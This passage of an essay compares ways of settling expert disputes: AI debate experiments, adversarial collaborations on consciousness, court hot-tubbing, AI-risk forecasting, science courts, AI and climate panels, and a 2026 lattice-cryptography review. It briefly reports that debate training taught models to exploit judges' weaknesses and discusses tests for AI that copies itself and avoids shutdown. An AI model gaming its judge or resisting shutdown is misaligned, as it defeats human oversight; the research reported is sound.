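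Discussion did not improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people spent three to ten minutes discussing the debate they had read, and 63.0% of participants were right beforehand and 62.2% afterwards. People can't check what the United States did in the 1970s by thinking harder about it, the way they can check the solution to the card puzzle.

### AI judges and the minorities that gave way

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this may have been chance, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the facts were probably in these models' training data already, so a debate could add little new information but could still mislead them. Rahman and colleagues got better results from AI judges on claims about COVID-19. After a debate,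 GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as people, and 78.5% of the time when they told it to judge as a person with a particular background and beliefs.

To study disagreement among judges, Carro and colleagues told some AI judges to start from a true belief about the general topic and others to start from a false one. They then had panels of three or seven judges discuss the debate they had read. In panels made up only of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority often gave way to the majority. Minority judges who had started from the true belief were more confident on average than those who had started from the false one, but they gave way more often (26% against 18% in panels of three). This difference could be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that the truth has an advantage in such discussions.

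A demand for consensus led more than half of the minority judges to change their answers, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

Panels did better when the judges were different models playing people of different backgrounds. Discussion raised the accuracy of these seven-member panels from 58% to 64%. Among judges in the minority, 28% of those who were wrong changed their answers, compared with 11% of those who were right. Carro and colleagues varied the models and the backgrounds together, so they can't tell which made the difference. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, much as voters do when they all follow the same debate, so discussion among them may only make a shared mistake look like a considered judgement.

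### One objection that the judge checks

Judges differ in how they use criticism. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026), one AI model wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic then said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Because the critic was free to agree, it was more like Nemeth's sincere dissenter than a devil's advocate.

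Elasky and colleagues tested five combinations of experts and judges. In three of them, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from early 2026, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with a critic than when it heard only from the model that had produced the solution. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, and the gain came mainly from judges approving fewer incorrect solutions. In the other two combinations, the critic made no difference.

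In the successful combinations, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling good solutions from bad ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For instance, if the critic claimed that a program failed on a certain input, the judge could work through that input to check. In one of the unsuccessful combinations, which used OpenAI's open models from 2025, the researchers reviewed correct verdicts to see whether the judge had done its own checking. It had done so in 82% of those reached when only the solver spoke, but in only 31% of those reached when a critic also spoke. With a critic present, the judge had begun to summarise the two sides instead of testing what they said. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the finding is consistent with Dewey's views.

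Elasky and colleagues also removed the later speeches, so the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first response. In the combinations where the critic helped, the verdict stayed the same in 94% to 99% of cases. Nearly all the benefit came from a single independent criticism rather than from the rebuttals that followed.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the researchers compared debate with different alternatives. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues compared it with a single advocate who was wrong about half the time, so many judges in that condition never heard anyone defend the right answer. Jiang and colleagues also compared debate with separate advice from both experts, so their judges heard the right answer defended in either case. The judges did worse when the experts then argued with each other. Together with the result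 on rebuttals, this suggests that judges benefit from hearing a second side, which is all that Mill's case for debate requires, but gain little from the exchange that follows.

Debate also appears to be better at disclosing evidence than at testing an argument that the judge can't follow. According to Carro and colleagues, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. Carro's participants lacked facts that a debater could tell them. Jiang's judges had to assess chains of reasoning in advanced science, and hearing two experts contradict each other didn't make that easier.

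The judges also differed in ability. Rahman's participants were right 70% of the time after a debate and Carro's 58%. In the formula, debate and collaboration did equally well when the judge was right 64% of the time, which lies between the two. But that figure applies to Jiang's experts and questions. On easier questions, the experts might agree on the truth more often, and the judge would then need to be more accurate than that for debate to win. None of these studies had people judge the same experts after both a debate and a collaboration, so the only direct comparison of the two methods used AI judges that were already outdated when it was published.

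These studies also do not test the full 2018 proposal, in which debaters improve through training. Carro and colleagues describe early work on such training, which has had mixed results. Wells and colleagues (2026) found that training by debate made models more accurate in mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

These experiments barely address Dewey's complaint that discussion seldom originates new plans. In the debates, someone had given the right answer before the argument began. In Jiang and colleagues' procedure, an expert could keep its own answer or adopt the other's, but could not propose a third, so if both experts were wrong, they could not reach the right answer.

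## Opponents who design a test together

The AI experts in these experiments could argue or cooperate, but they could not collect new facts. People who disagree often can, and some have done so together. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents jointly design a test and say beforehand what result each expects. They still compete, but to predict the result rather than to persuade an audience.

Two psychologists, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, designed experiments together in the 1980s to settle a disagreement. Latham had found that people perform as well when a manager assigns their goal as when they help set it, while Erez had found that they perform worse with assigned goals. With Edwin Locke, a colleague they both trusted, as mediator, they looked for differences between their earlier experiments and tested which ones mattered. Both sets of results were sound, but performance depended more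 on how a goal was assigned than on who chose it. Most of the conflict arose because Erez's experimenters had simply announced the goals, while Latham's had explained the reasons for them.

In *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations*, Mayo credits the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with naming the method in 2003. Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock have since become its main advocates. In *Keep your enemies close* (2022), they and two colleagues complain that scholars too often do research to score points and choose definitions that protect their own theories. They want journals to make adversarial collaboration part of peer review, because researchers are often reluctant to join one voluntarily.

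### From a quarrel to a prediction

The opponents begin by stating their claims precisely enough for an observation to contradict them. They then look for a test that both accept. Each has a strong reason to object to a design that favours the other, so neither can easily dismiss the design they agree on. Before anyone analyses the data, each side writes down what it expects and what result would count against it. People with no stake in the answer collect the data, and an arbiter may settle disputes. The opponents publish the result whichever side it favours, and anyone who still disagrees about what it means says so in the report.

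Some tests are much better than others at narrowing a dispute. Suppose two engineers, Ruth and Omar, disagree about whether a bridge is safe. Ruth thinks there is a 40% chance that it is unsafe, and Omar thinks 10%, so they are 30 points apart. They agree to test one of its bolts. Ruth thinks the bolt has a 50% chance of failing, and would raise her estimate to 60% if it failed and lower it to 20% if it held. Omar thinks the bolt has a 10% chance of failing, and would move to 55% if it failed and 5% if it held. They will end up 5 points apart if the bolt fails and 15 if it holds, so the test will at least halve the gap.

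Now suppose Omar also thinks the bolt is as likely to fail as to hold, and would move only to 18% or 2%. The gap would then be 42 points if the bolt failed and 18 if it held. The average is 30 points, the same as before the test. So a good test is one where the opponents expect different results but largely agree on what each result would mean.

### Two theories of consciousness

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a large test by the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself, and the theory's defenders locate it mainly at the back of the cortex. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information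 about it widely, in a burst of activity called ignition. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is central to this broadcast in this theory.

Leading defenders of both theories, including Giulio Tononi for the first and Stanislas Dehaene for the second, co-authored the plan for the test, published as *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023). Researchers committed to neither theory then ran the experiment. They showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They scanned most participants from outside the head, but recorded from 34 epilepsy patients through electrodes in their brains.

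The first prediction concerned where the brain holds information about what a person sees. A computer program could tell whether patients were looking at a face or an object with more than 95% accuracy using activity at the back of the cortex, and with about 70% accuracy using activity in the prefrontal cortex. It could also use activity at the back to tell which way a face was turned, but with prefrontal activity it did little or no better than guessing. People are conscious of which way a face is turned, so this result was hard to explain under the workspace theory.

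The second was about timing. Defenders of integrated information theory expected activity at the back to last as long as the image did. Defenders of the workspace theory expected one burst at the front when the image appeared and another when it vanished. Of 657 electrodes at the back, 25 tracked how long the image lasted, enough to pass by the criteria both camps had accepted. None of the 655 electrodes at the front showed the two bursts.

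The third was about connections between brain areas. Integrated information theory required lasting synchrony between areas at the back, and the workspace theory required brief synchrony between the front and the areas that respond to faces or objects. Neither pattern appeared on the measure the camps had agreed to use. A second, exploratory measure fitted the workspace theory better, but only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered for integrated information theory, compared with 472 at the front.

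Each theory therefore failed a prediction that its defenders had accepted as important. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and asked readers to weigh the evidence themselves. In interpreting the results, defenders of integrated information theory stressed the lasting activity at the back of the cortex, while Dehaene stressed the information at the front. He also objected that the experiment could not separate conscious perception from unconscious processing because every image had been clearly visible. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026), defenders of the workspace theory have also published their own reading of the data.

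The camps had agreed on what would count as a failed prediction, but not on how much of a theory a failed prediction would refute. Ferrante and colleagues point out that the experiment tested where and when each theory's process should occur in the brain, not the mathematical or computational idea at its core. A defender can say the process occurs somewhere else and keep the idea. The test did not calm the field either. In September 2023, a few months after the consortium presented its first results, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They thought journalists had made it sound far better supported than it was.

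The more definite gain is for researchers outside both camps, who can now use the recordings, including those in *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* (2026), to test their own theories. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further test of the same two theories, planned in monkeys and mice.

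### Do opponents change their minds?

The main objection to the method is that the opponents rarely give way. Kahneman himself said in his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration* that "people don't change their minds."

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports a survey of 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 of these projects. About 34% said they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Nobody said the results had favoured the opponent's view more than their own, and five complained that the opponent had not changed their view enough. Isch and colleagues knew of no collaboration in which one side had openly admitted a thorough defeat. They had written to 87 people, and everyone who replied came from a project that was published or nearly so, so adversarial collaborations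 in general may go worse than these answers suggest.

These answers do not prove that the scholars were stubborn. If both sides are usually right about some circumstances and wrong about others, as Latham and Erez were, neither should abandon its position entirely. One arbiter said that nobody's results had yet justified a complete change of mind, and that both sides had perhaps exaggerated beforehand. But people who interpret every result in their own favour would give much the same answers, so a survey taken afterwards can't show which explanation is right. Scholars who suspect that their theory is weak may also refuse to take part, which would make clear defeats rare.

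A better reply is that other people can learn from the test even if the opponents don't. Mill made the same argument for debate, but his bystander had to judge between two speakers who might both be misleading. Someone who reads an adversarial collaboration can compare each side's written prediction with the result, without having to trust what either side says later. A student deciding which theory of consciousness to work on doesn't need Dehaene or Tononi to concede. But Isch and colleagues surveyed only the people who ran the projects, so their results don't show how much readers learned.

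Many participants became more sceptical of published experiments after seeing how easily a researcher can choose a design that supports an argument. Of the 29 participants, 27 said they would work with an opponent again, although nine of these would want the right partner or question.

### Experts who testify together

In court, someone other than the experts decides, so it matters less whether the experts persuade each other. Courts have long distrusted experts the parties hire. In *Using the "Hot Tub"*, Rares (2017) describes a case in which the English judge Sir George Jessel had once acted, where the solicitor consulted 68 experts before finding one who supported the client.

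Rares, a judge of the Federal Court of Australia, describes the procedure Australian courts developed in response. Its official name is concurrent expert evidence, and lawyers call it the hot tub. The opposing experts first meet without lawyers and write a joint report that lists what they agree on, what they disagree on, and briefly why. At the trial they take the oath together. Each explains what the main issues are, and they can comment on each other's answers and question each other. The lawyers then cross-examine them one topic at a time.

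The experts often find that they have been answering different questions. In one case, two of them disagreed about whether a family's home should count as part of its investments. One was asking how risky all the family's assets were together, while the other was asking how likely the family was to lose its home because of the investments. Once they realized this, they agreed on most of the analysis.

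Sometimes a real but smaller disagreement remains. Rares was a barrister in a dispute over the value of an easement, a right to use part of someone else's land. The experts' reports made a pile more than a metre high, yet nearly all the experts except the valuers settled their differences in joint reports. One side's valuers put the easement at $20 million to $30 million, and the other side's put it at about $1 million. The valuers' evidence took a day and a quarter, and Rares thinks separate cross-examinations would have taken well over six days.

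A court can order experts to meet, whereas scientists can refuse to work with an opponent. After a trial of concurrent expert evidence in Manchester, an interim report recommended that judges be able to impose the procedure whether or not the parties agreed, according to HSF Kramer's *Concurrent expert evidence hot tubbing recommended as optional procedure* (2012). The English courts added the procedure to their rules in 2013.

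Three years later, the Civil Justice Council's *Concurrent Expert Evidence and 'Hot-Tubbing' in English Litigation Since the 'Jackson Reforms'* (2016) surveyed people who had used it. 83% of judges, 84% of lawyers and 60% of experts thought it improved the quality of the evidence. Every judge said it had helped in deciding disputed points. Only a third of judges and 28% of lawyers thought it saved the parties money, perhaps because a shorter trial requires more preparation.

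These are opinions, and nobody checked whether the judges reached the right answer more often. The experts were also almost evenly split on whether they gave evidence more neutrally this way (44% yes, 42% no). Having a specialist in the next chair who would notice a bad argument may matter more. In the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Concurrent Expert Evidence* (2016), Lord Justice Jackson, who brought the procedure to England, reported that it stopped experts from "getting away with" flawed evidence.

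The procedure has its own risks. Critics fear that the more confident expert will win, and one expert told the Civil Justice Council that it was almost a case of "who dominates wins". Nearly 40% of the experts said the judge had not put the same questions to both sides. Much depends on the judge, and more so since England changed its rules. Edmond, Ferguson and Ward explain in *Assessing concurrent expert evidence* that the change aims to steer courts towards judge-led questioning. This brings an inquisitorial element into an adversarial trial, and a judge who doesn't understand the science may not know what to ask.

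### Forecasts of an AI catastrophe

Expert witnesses usually argue about something that has already happened. Agreeing on a test is much harder when the dispute is about the distant future, as a project on the risks of AI found in 2023.

In a tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts and skilled general forecasters gave very different estimates of the danger from AI and failed to persuade each other. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) describe a follow-up held the next year in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. All the concerned participants were experts in the field, and nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting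 at least a million years.

The two groups read, wrote and talked for eight weeks. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments had little to do with even that small fall. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so their disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding.

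Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups to look for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Ruth and Omar's bolt narrowed their disagreement far more. The groups' other leading cruxes barely overlapped, which means that much of the evidence that would change one group's forecasts would not change the other's. Concerned participants' cruxes were mostly about how research on controlling AI would go, while sceptics' were about whether lethal technologies would appear or an AI system would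 actually seek power.

The groups' forecasts were closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included other very bad outcomes, such as a collapse in human well-being. The median forecast was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

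The superforecasters underestimated short-term AI progress. A September 2025 follow-up to the 2022 tournament found that they had given a probability of only 9.7% to results that AI systems later achieved on standard tests, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The experts also underestimated the systems. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less about the speed of AI, but a much weaker reason to distrust their forecasts about extinction, because someone can expect very capable AI and still doubt that it will kill everyone. Most of the 2023 questions will not have answers until 2030.

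### What two AI camps could agree on

Two other camps looked for a test that could be settled sooner but did not find one. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, expect AI to radically transform the world within about a decade. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, expect it to spread gradually, as electricity did. In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

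*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) lists eleven points on which the two camps agree. Both thought, for example, that AI would soon match human experts on most existing tests but might still fail at booking a flight. They mainly disagree about whether AI that can do almost everything people do will arrive soon, and about what would hold it back. They said they were working on measurements that would show early which future was coming.

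Both camps predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which already looks doubtful. Ten months after they published this, OpenAI's agents solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem. The two camps may not have had mathematics in mind, but few people who read the prediction in 2025 would have expected that proof in 2026. When opponents agree, readers have good reason to think that neither is exaggerating for the sake of the argument, but both can still be making the same mistake.

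### When there is no test to agree on

The AI disputes show two reasons why opponents may lack a test. The decisive event may be decades away, or both sides may expect the same things to happen until it is too late to act on their difference. People may also interpret any result through a broader worldview, which no single experiment can settle. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this problem in their guide to AI as Normal Technology, explaining why it is hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027* and to understand one worldview while committed to another.

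People may still be able to decide what to do. One sceptic in the 2023 project said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. The two camps in the joint statement also agreed on three policies that a government could adopt without knowing which camp is right: requiring companies to disclose their safety measures, having independent auditors evaluate AI systems, and strengthening protection for whistleblowers.

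That works best for measures with few downsides. If a government were considering a long halt to AI development, which might delay new medicine and growth, the difference between 0.12% and 20% would matter a great deal. Even two people who agreed on the number might disagree about the halt, because one cares more about patients who are ill now and the other about people not yet born.

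## Procedures for disputed facts about new technologies

Governments often have to decide about a new technology while experts still disagree and nobody has found a test that both sides accept. They can at least choose a procedure for working out what is known so far. These procedures differ in who gathers the evidence, who may object to it, who decides, and what ends the dispute.

### The science court

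In 1967, the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a procedure that journalists later nicknamed the science court. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) explains that he was concerned with "mixed decisions", which are partly scientific and partly moral or political, and which governments often have to make before scientists agree. Governments usually asked an advisory committee for help, but Kantrowitz objected that committee members often had preconceived ideas and did not have to answer to the public. He wanted the scientific part to be decided separately, by judges who were not also advocates, and the results to be published. In 1975 he added cross-examination and a permanent group of judges.

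The following year, President Gerald Ford's administration set up a task force, chaired by Kantrowitz, that worked out the steps. The court would invite interested groups to apply to argue each side, and would choose between them much as the government chooses contractors. Each side would list the facts its case depended on, and the other side would accept or challenge each statement. Scientists from neighbouring fields would act as judges and hear evidence and cross-examination on the challenged statements. The court would then publish the statements both sides accepted, its findings on the others, and the questions nobody could yet answer.

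Kantrowitz (1977), in *Science Court Experiment*, made clear that the court would not recommend a policy. Allan Mazur, a sociologist on the task force, had independently proposed a similar procedure, and *The Science Court* (Mazur, 1993) repeats an example from his proposal. Scientific judges might be able to say whether a given dose of radiation would cause a given number of cancers in a population, but they had no special wisdom about how many cancers people should accept in return for electricity.

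This is an adversarial procedure with better-qualified judges. The parties still gather the evidence, so a side with little money may find too little, as the economists' models of courts predict. But scientists are more likely than an ordinary judge to notice which of two interpretations fits the data. Exchanging lists also stops advocates from disputing facts they would admit if asked directly.

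Critics attacked almost every part of the plan. The physicist Barry Casper argued that choosing which factual questions matter is already a political decision, an objection that applies to every procedure that tries to separate facts from values. Richard Talbott thought the choice of judges involved a contradiction, because anyone competent to understand a dispute has probably formed a firm view of it. Others feared that the public would treat the findings as final and overlook the qualifications, and that scientists who disagreed with the court would lose their funding. The anthropologist Margaret Mead was the plan's most famous critic when she arrived at a large meeting about it in September 1976, but by the end she favoured a trial.

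### Why the full trial never happened

By January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had endorsed an experiment. Within days Jimmy Carter replaced Ford as president, and his administration had other priorities. Kantrowitz later said that both sides in Washington were unwilling to help create an institution they might not be able to control.

The best-known attempt to hold a science court was in Minnesota, where the new governor suggested one in 1977 for a dispute about a high-voltage power line. A mediator tried for about a year to get the electricity companies and the line's opponents to agree to it, but failed. Critics took this as proof that the idea would never work, while supporters replied that the dispute was already too far advanced. Kantrowitz, who invented the procedure, claimed two successes. He said the threat of a science court had brought experts together to discuss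 routine breast X-rays for women under 50, after which professional societies changed their advice. He also said a federal agency had used the procedure to compare designs for fusion reactors. These are his own accounts, and neither case was the public trial that the task force had planned.

Mazur ran a small trial of such a procedure on the question of whether the electromagnetic fields around power lines harm people. He found that the leading scientists on the two sides had testified at the same hearings during a three-year controversy but had never discussed their disagreement with each other. Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, who thought the fields were dangerous, gave him a list of factual claims. Their opponents replied that the claims were vague and untestable. Becker and Marino rewrote them, and the opponents generally thought the new list was much better. Mazur stopped there because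 he had wanted to find out whether the factual questions could be isolated. Kantrowitz held similar hearings at universities on the chemicals that leaked at Love Canal in New York State and on missile defence.

Once the two sides in these trials had compared their claims point by point, few disagreements remained, and nobody could settle those because the data did not exist. Mazur concluded that judges would have had nothing to do, and would now replace them with a referee who helps the opponents write the two lists. Opposing experts write very similar joint reports for Australian and English courts.

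That conclusion rests on a handful of university exercises, and Mazur probably takes it too far. Sometimes good data exist and one side refuses to accept them. If a company that sold acid-reducing drugs had still denied in 1995 that antibiotics prevent ulcers from returning, a referee could only have recorded the denial, while a judge could have said that the trials showed the company was wrong.

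Mazur also noticed that the losing side in the political argument always wanted to take part, while the winning side always had to be pushed. A company that already has permission to build a power line gains little if a court finds the line harmless, and may lose the line if the court finds it harmful. Any voluntary procedure will have this problem, which a civil court avoids because a defendant who stays away can lose the case.

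### Panels that report on AI

Most governments still rely on panels of experts. Panel members usually gather evidence from published research and decide together what it shows, so nobody has the job of arguing for either side.

The *International AI Safety Report* began with a summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published on 3 February 2026. An advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations comments on the drafts, but the experts who write the report have the final say on its content. The report describes what AI systems can do, what risks they create and how well the safeguards work, and makes no policy recommendations.

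The report deals with dissent mainly by describing it. For example, it states that experts disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI systems. This is more honest than giving an average, since the average of two opposed forecasts may be a number nobody believes. But readers can't follow the argument between a critic and the writers, or see why the writers rejected an objection.

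Open review allows outsiders to check whether a report's authors had an answer to an objection. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, lets anyone who declares relevant expertise comment on its drafts. The authors still decide what the report says, but they must answer every comment in writing. Separate editors check that they have done so, and the IPCC publishes the comments and answers. Its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change drew 78,007 comments.

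The 2021 climate report took about three years. A report on AI that took that long would describe systems that nobody used any more, and even an annual one dates quickly. The second *International AI Safety Report* came out seven months before AI agents solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem. Bengio's group has tried to keep up by publishing short updates between editions, but these leave even less time for outsiders to object.

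The United Nations General Assembly established a second panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members answered an open call, must declare conflicts of interest, and serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They must produce a yearly summary that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. Governments then discuss the summary at a global meeting, with the first scheduled for Geneva in July 2026. By contrast, governments approve the IPCC's summary line by line before publication, which makes it harder for them to disown the findings later but gives them a chance to weaken the wording.

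A panel with wide membership includes more of the disagreement. A group of 40 that must write one summary can report its disagreements or choose wording vague enough for everyone to accept. The vague version looks more like a consensus but is less useful to a minister.

Neither panel can make a government accept its authority. According to Time, the United States declined to support the second *International AI Safety Report* after supporting the first. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the members of the UN panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach by the UN. The panel had not yet published any findings for the United States to dispute, so the objection was about who should assess AI, and the panel can't answer that with evidence.

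### A challenge from one side

People who distrust a panel may set up a rival one. In 2017 the physicist Steven Koonin proposed that the American government appoint a "red team" to attack the mainstream assessments of climate science, and a "blue team" to defend them. In 2025 the US Department of Energy appointed a group of critics, but no team to defend the assessments.

The energy secretary, Chris Wright, chose five people for the department's Climate Working Group: Koonin, the climate scientists John Christy, Judith Curry and Roy Spencer, and the economist Ross McKitrick. All five were already known as critics of the mainstream assessments. They worked in private for about two months, and the department published their report on 29 July 2025. They argued that climate models tend to exaggerate warming, that carbon dioxide probably does less economic damage than most people believe, and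 that American policy would have an undetectably small effect on the climate. That day, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited their work in proposing to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. The finding was the legal basis for federal limits on emissions from cars.

Other scientists could object only after publication, and had about a month to do so. The climate scientists Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp organised a reply from more than 85 researchers, which went through the report chapter by chapter in over 400 pages. Some scientists complained that the group had misused their work. Zeke Hausfather said it ignored the conclusion of his 2019 paper, that past climate models generally predicted warming well, and used a single figure from the supplementary material to cast doubt on the models. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine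 also quickly produced an assessment, which concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had since become stronger.

The department was wrong to give advocates the job of a panel, though choosing stubborn critics was not wrong in itself, as Popper would have agreed. In a science court, the five would have had to exchange lists of claims with people like Dessler before anybody published a finding, and Hausfather's complaint would have come up then. Instead, the EPA used the report before anyone outside the government could check it.

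In August 2025 the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, two campaign groups, sued the department. American law requires federal advisory committees to have a fair balance of viewpoints and to open their meetings and records to the public. Wright dissolved the group in early September, just after the comment period ended, so it never answered the comments as an official body. In January 2026 William Young, a federal judge in Massachusetts, ruled that the department had broken the law. The ruling concerned how the department set up and ran the group, so he did not have to decide whether the five were right about the climate.

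The EPA withdrew the 2009 finding anyway, in February 2026. It said it was not relying on the group's report, and mainly argued that the law had never given it the power to regulate these emissions. The critics had therefore won both the argument about the report and the court case without changing the policy. This fits Mazur's view that such disputes are primarily political once they reach the public, and only secondarily about science.

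### Seventeen days in cryptography

Cryptographers had a very different kind of dispute at the end of 2026. Encryption protects data with mathematical problems that would take an attacker too long to solve. Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could solve the problems behind much of today's encryption. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore adopted replacements, known as post-quantum standards. Two of these, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

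*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reported that on 16 November Anthropic gave independent cryptographers and the US government drafts of some results that an unreleased version of Claude had found. Rumours spread for two weeks. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reported that some people falsely claimed on social media that RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods, had been broken. Meanwhile, 21 cryptographers from universities and companies formed a panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). On 30 November Anthropic published four papers and the panel published its assessment of them.

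One paper described a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice that the two standards use, and the other three gave reasons to trust lattice encryption. *人类最强加密防线被破解？* (每日天使, 2026), a Chinese account, counted 541 pages and 132 main theorems, all checked in Lean. Reviewers could hardly have checked so many proofs by hand in two weeks. Because a computer had checked them, the panel could concentrate on what the theorems meant for encryption that people use.

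The answer depended on the difference between an attack that improves on earlier ones as the problem grows and one that is fast at a realistic size. Suppose the best earlier attack takes 2^(*n*/2) steps, where *n* is the size of each component of the lattice, and a new attack takes 2^(20(log₂ *n*)²) steps. When *n* is 256, the old attack takes 2^128 steps, which is already too many to run, and the new one takes 2^1280. When *n* is 8,192, the old attack takes 2^4096 steps and the new one takes 2^3380. The new attack is an advance in mathematics, but it is faster than the old one only at sizes where neither is practical.

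These numbers are invented, but the real case is similar. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and get stronger by using more components, and the computation needed for the new attack rises steeply with the number of components. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimated that breaking even the weakest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The panel thought somebody would probably improve the attack soon, and said the important question was whether the improvements would make the standards easier to break. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), thought the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone could reduce the computation that extra components add.

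That is a crux, which opponents in other disputes look for and often can't find. Cryptographers who worry about lattices and those who don't can work on the same question, and both will recognise an answer. They also agreed about what to do in the meantime. The panel advised people to keep moving to post-quantum encryption, because a quantum computer could break the older methods with far less effort than this attack requires. It also recommended using the strongest version of a standard that an application can support, combining methods that depend on different mathematics, and designing systems so that people can replace one method quickly.

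Others soon reached the same verdict. Writing for the security company Trail of Bits on 1 December, Ryan (2026) concluded in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Anthropic had said that its long-term confidence in the two standards had fallen. The two statements are compatible because NIST was addressing whether people should use the standards now, while Anthropic was addressing the long run.

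The process took 17 days from the first drafts, compared with 15 years for ulcers, partly because mathematicians do not have to wait a year to see whether patients relapse. The cryptographers also had no party to defend, although many had spent years working on lattices and would not have wanted them to fail.

Earlier in 2026, the designers of HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, had accepted a much worse result. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK. The newsletter qtonicquantum reports that the designers withdrew HAWK 17 hours after the attack became public. They had known about the attack since June, which gave them weeks to check the mathematics. HAWK had been open to attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review, which shows that a panel can miss a serious weakness when nobody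 has yet found the right objection.

The lattice inquiry still depended heavily on Anthropic, the company that began it. Anthropic reported that it had found no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the special structure that the standards use. The panel counted the failure to find a better quantum attack as meaningful evidence that those lattices are secure. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard Anthropic tried, so CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they had attempted, which systems had resisted, and how much effort they had spent on each.

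### Findings that the public can't see

In the same week, the public faced a claim it could not check. On 2 December, three US government bodies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the officials saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners of classified networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

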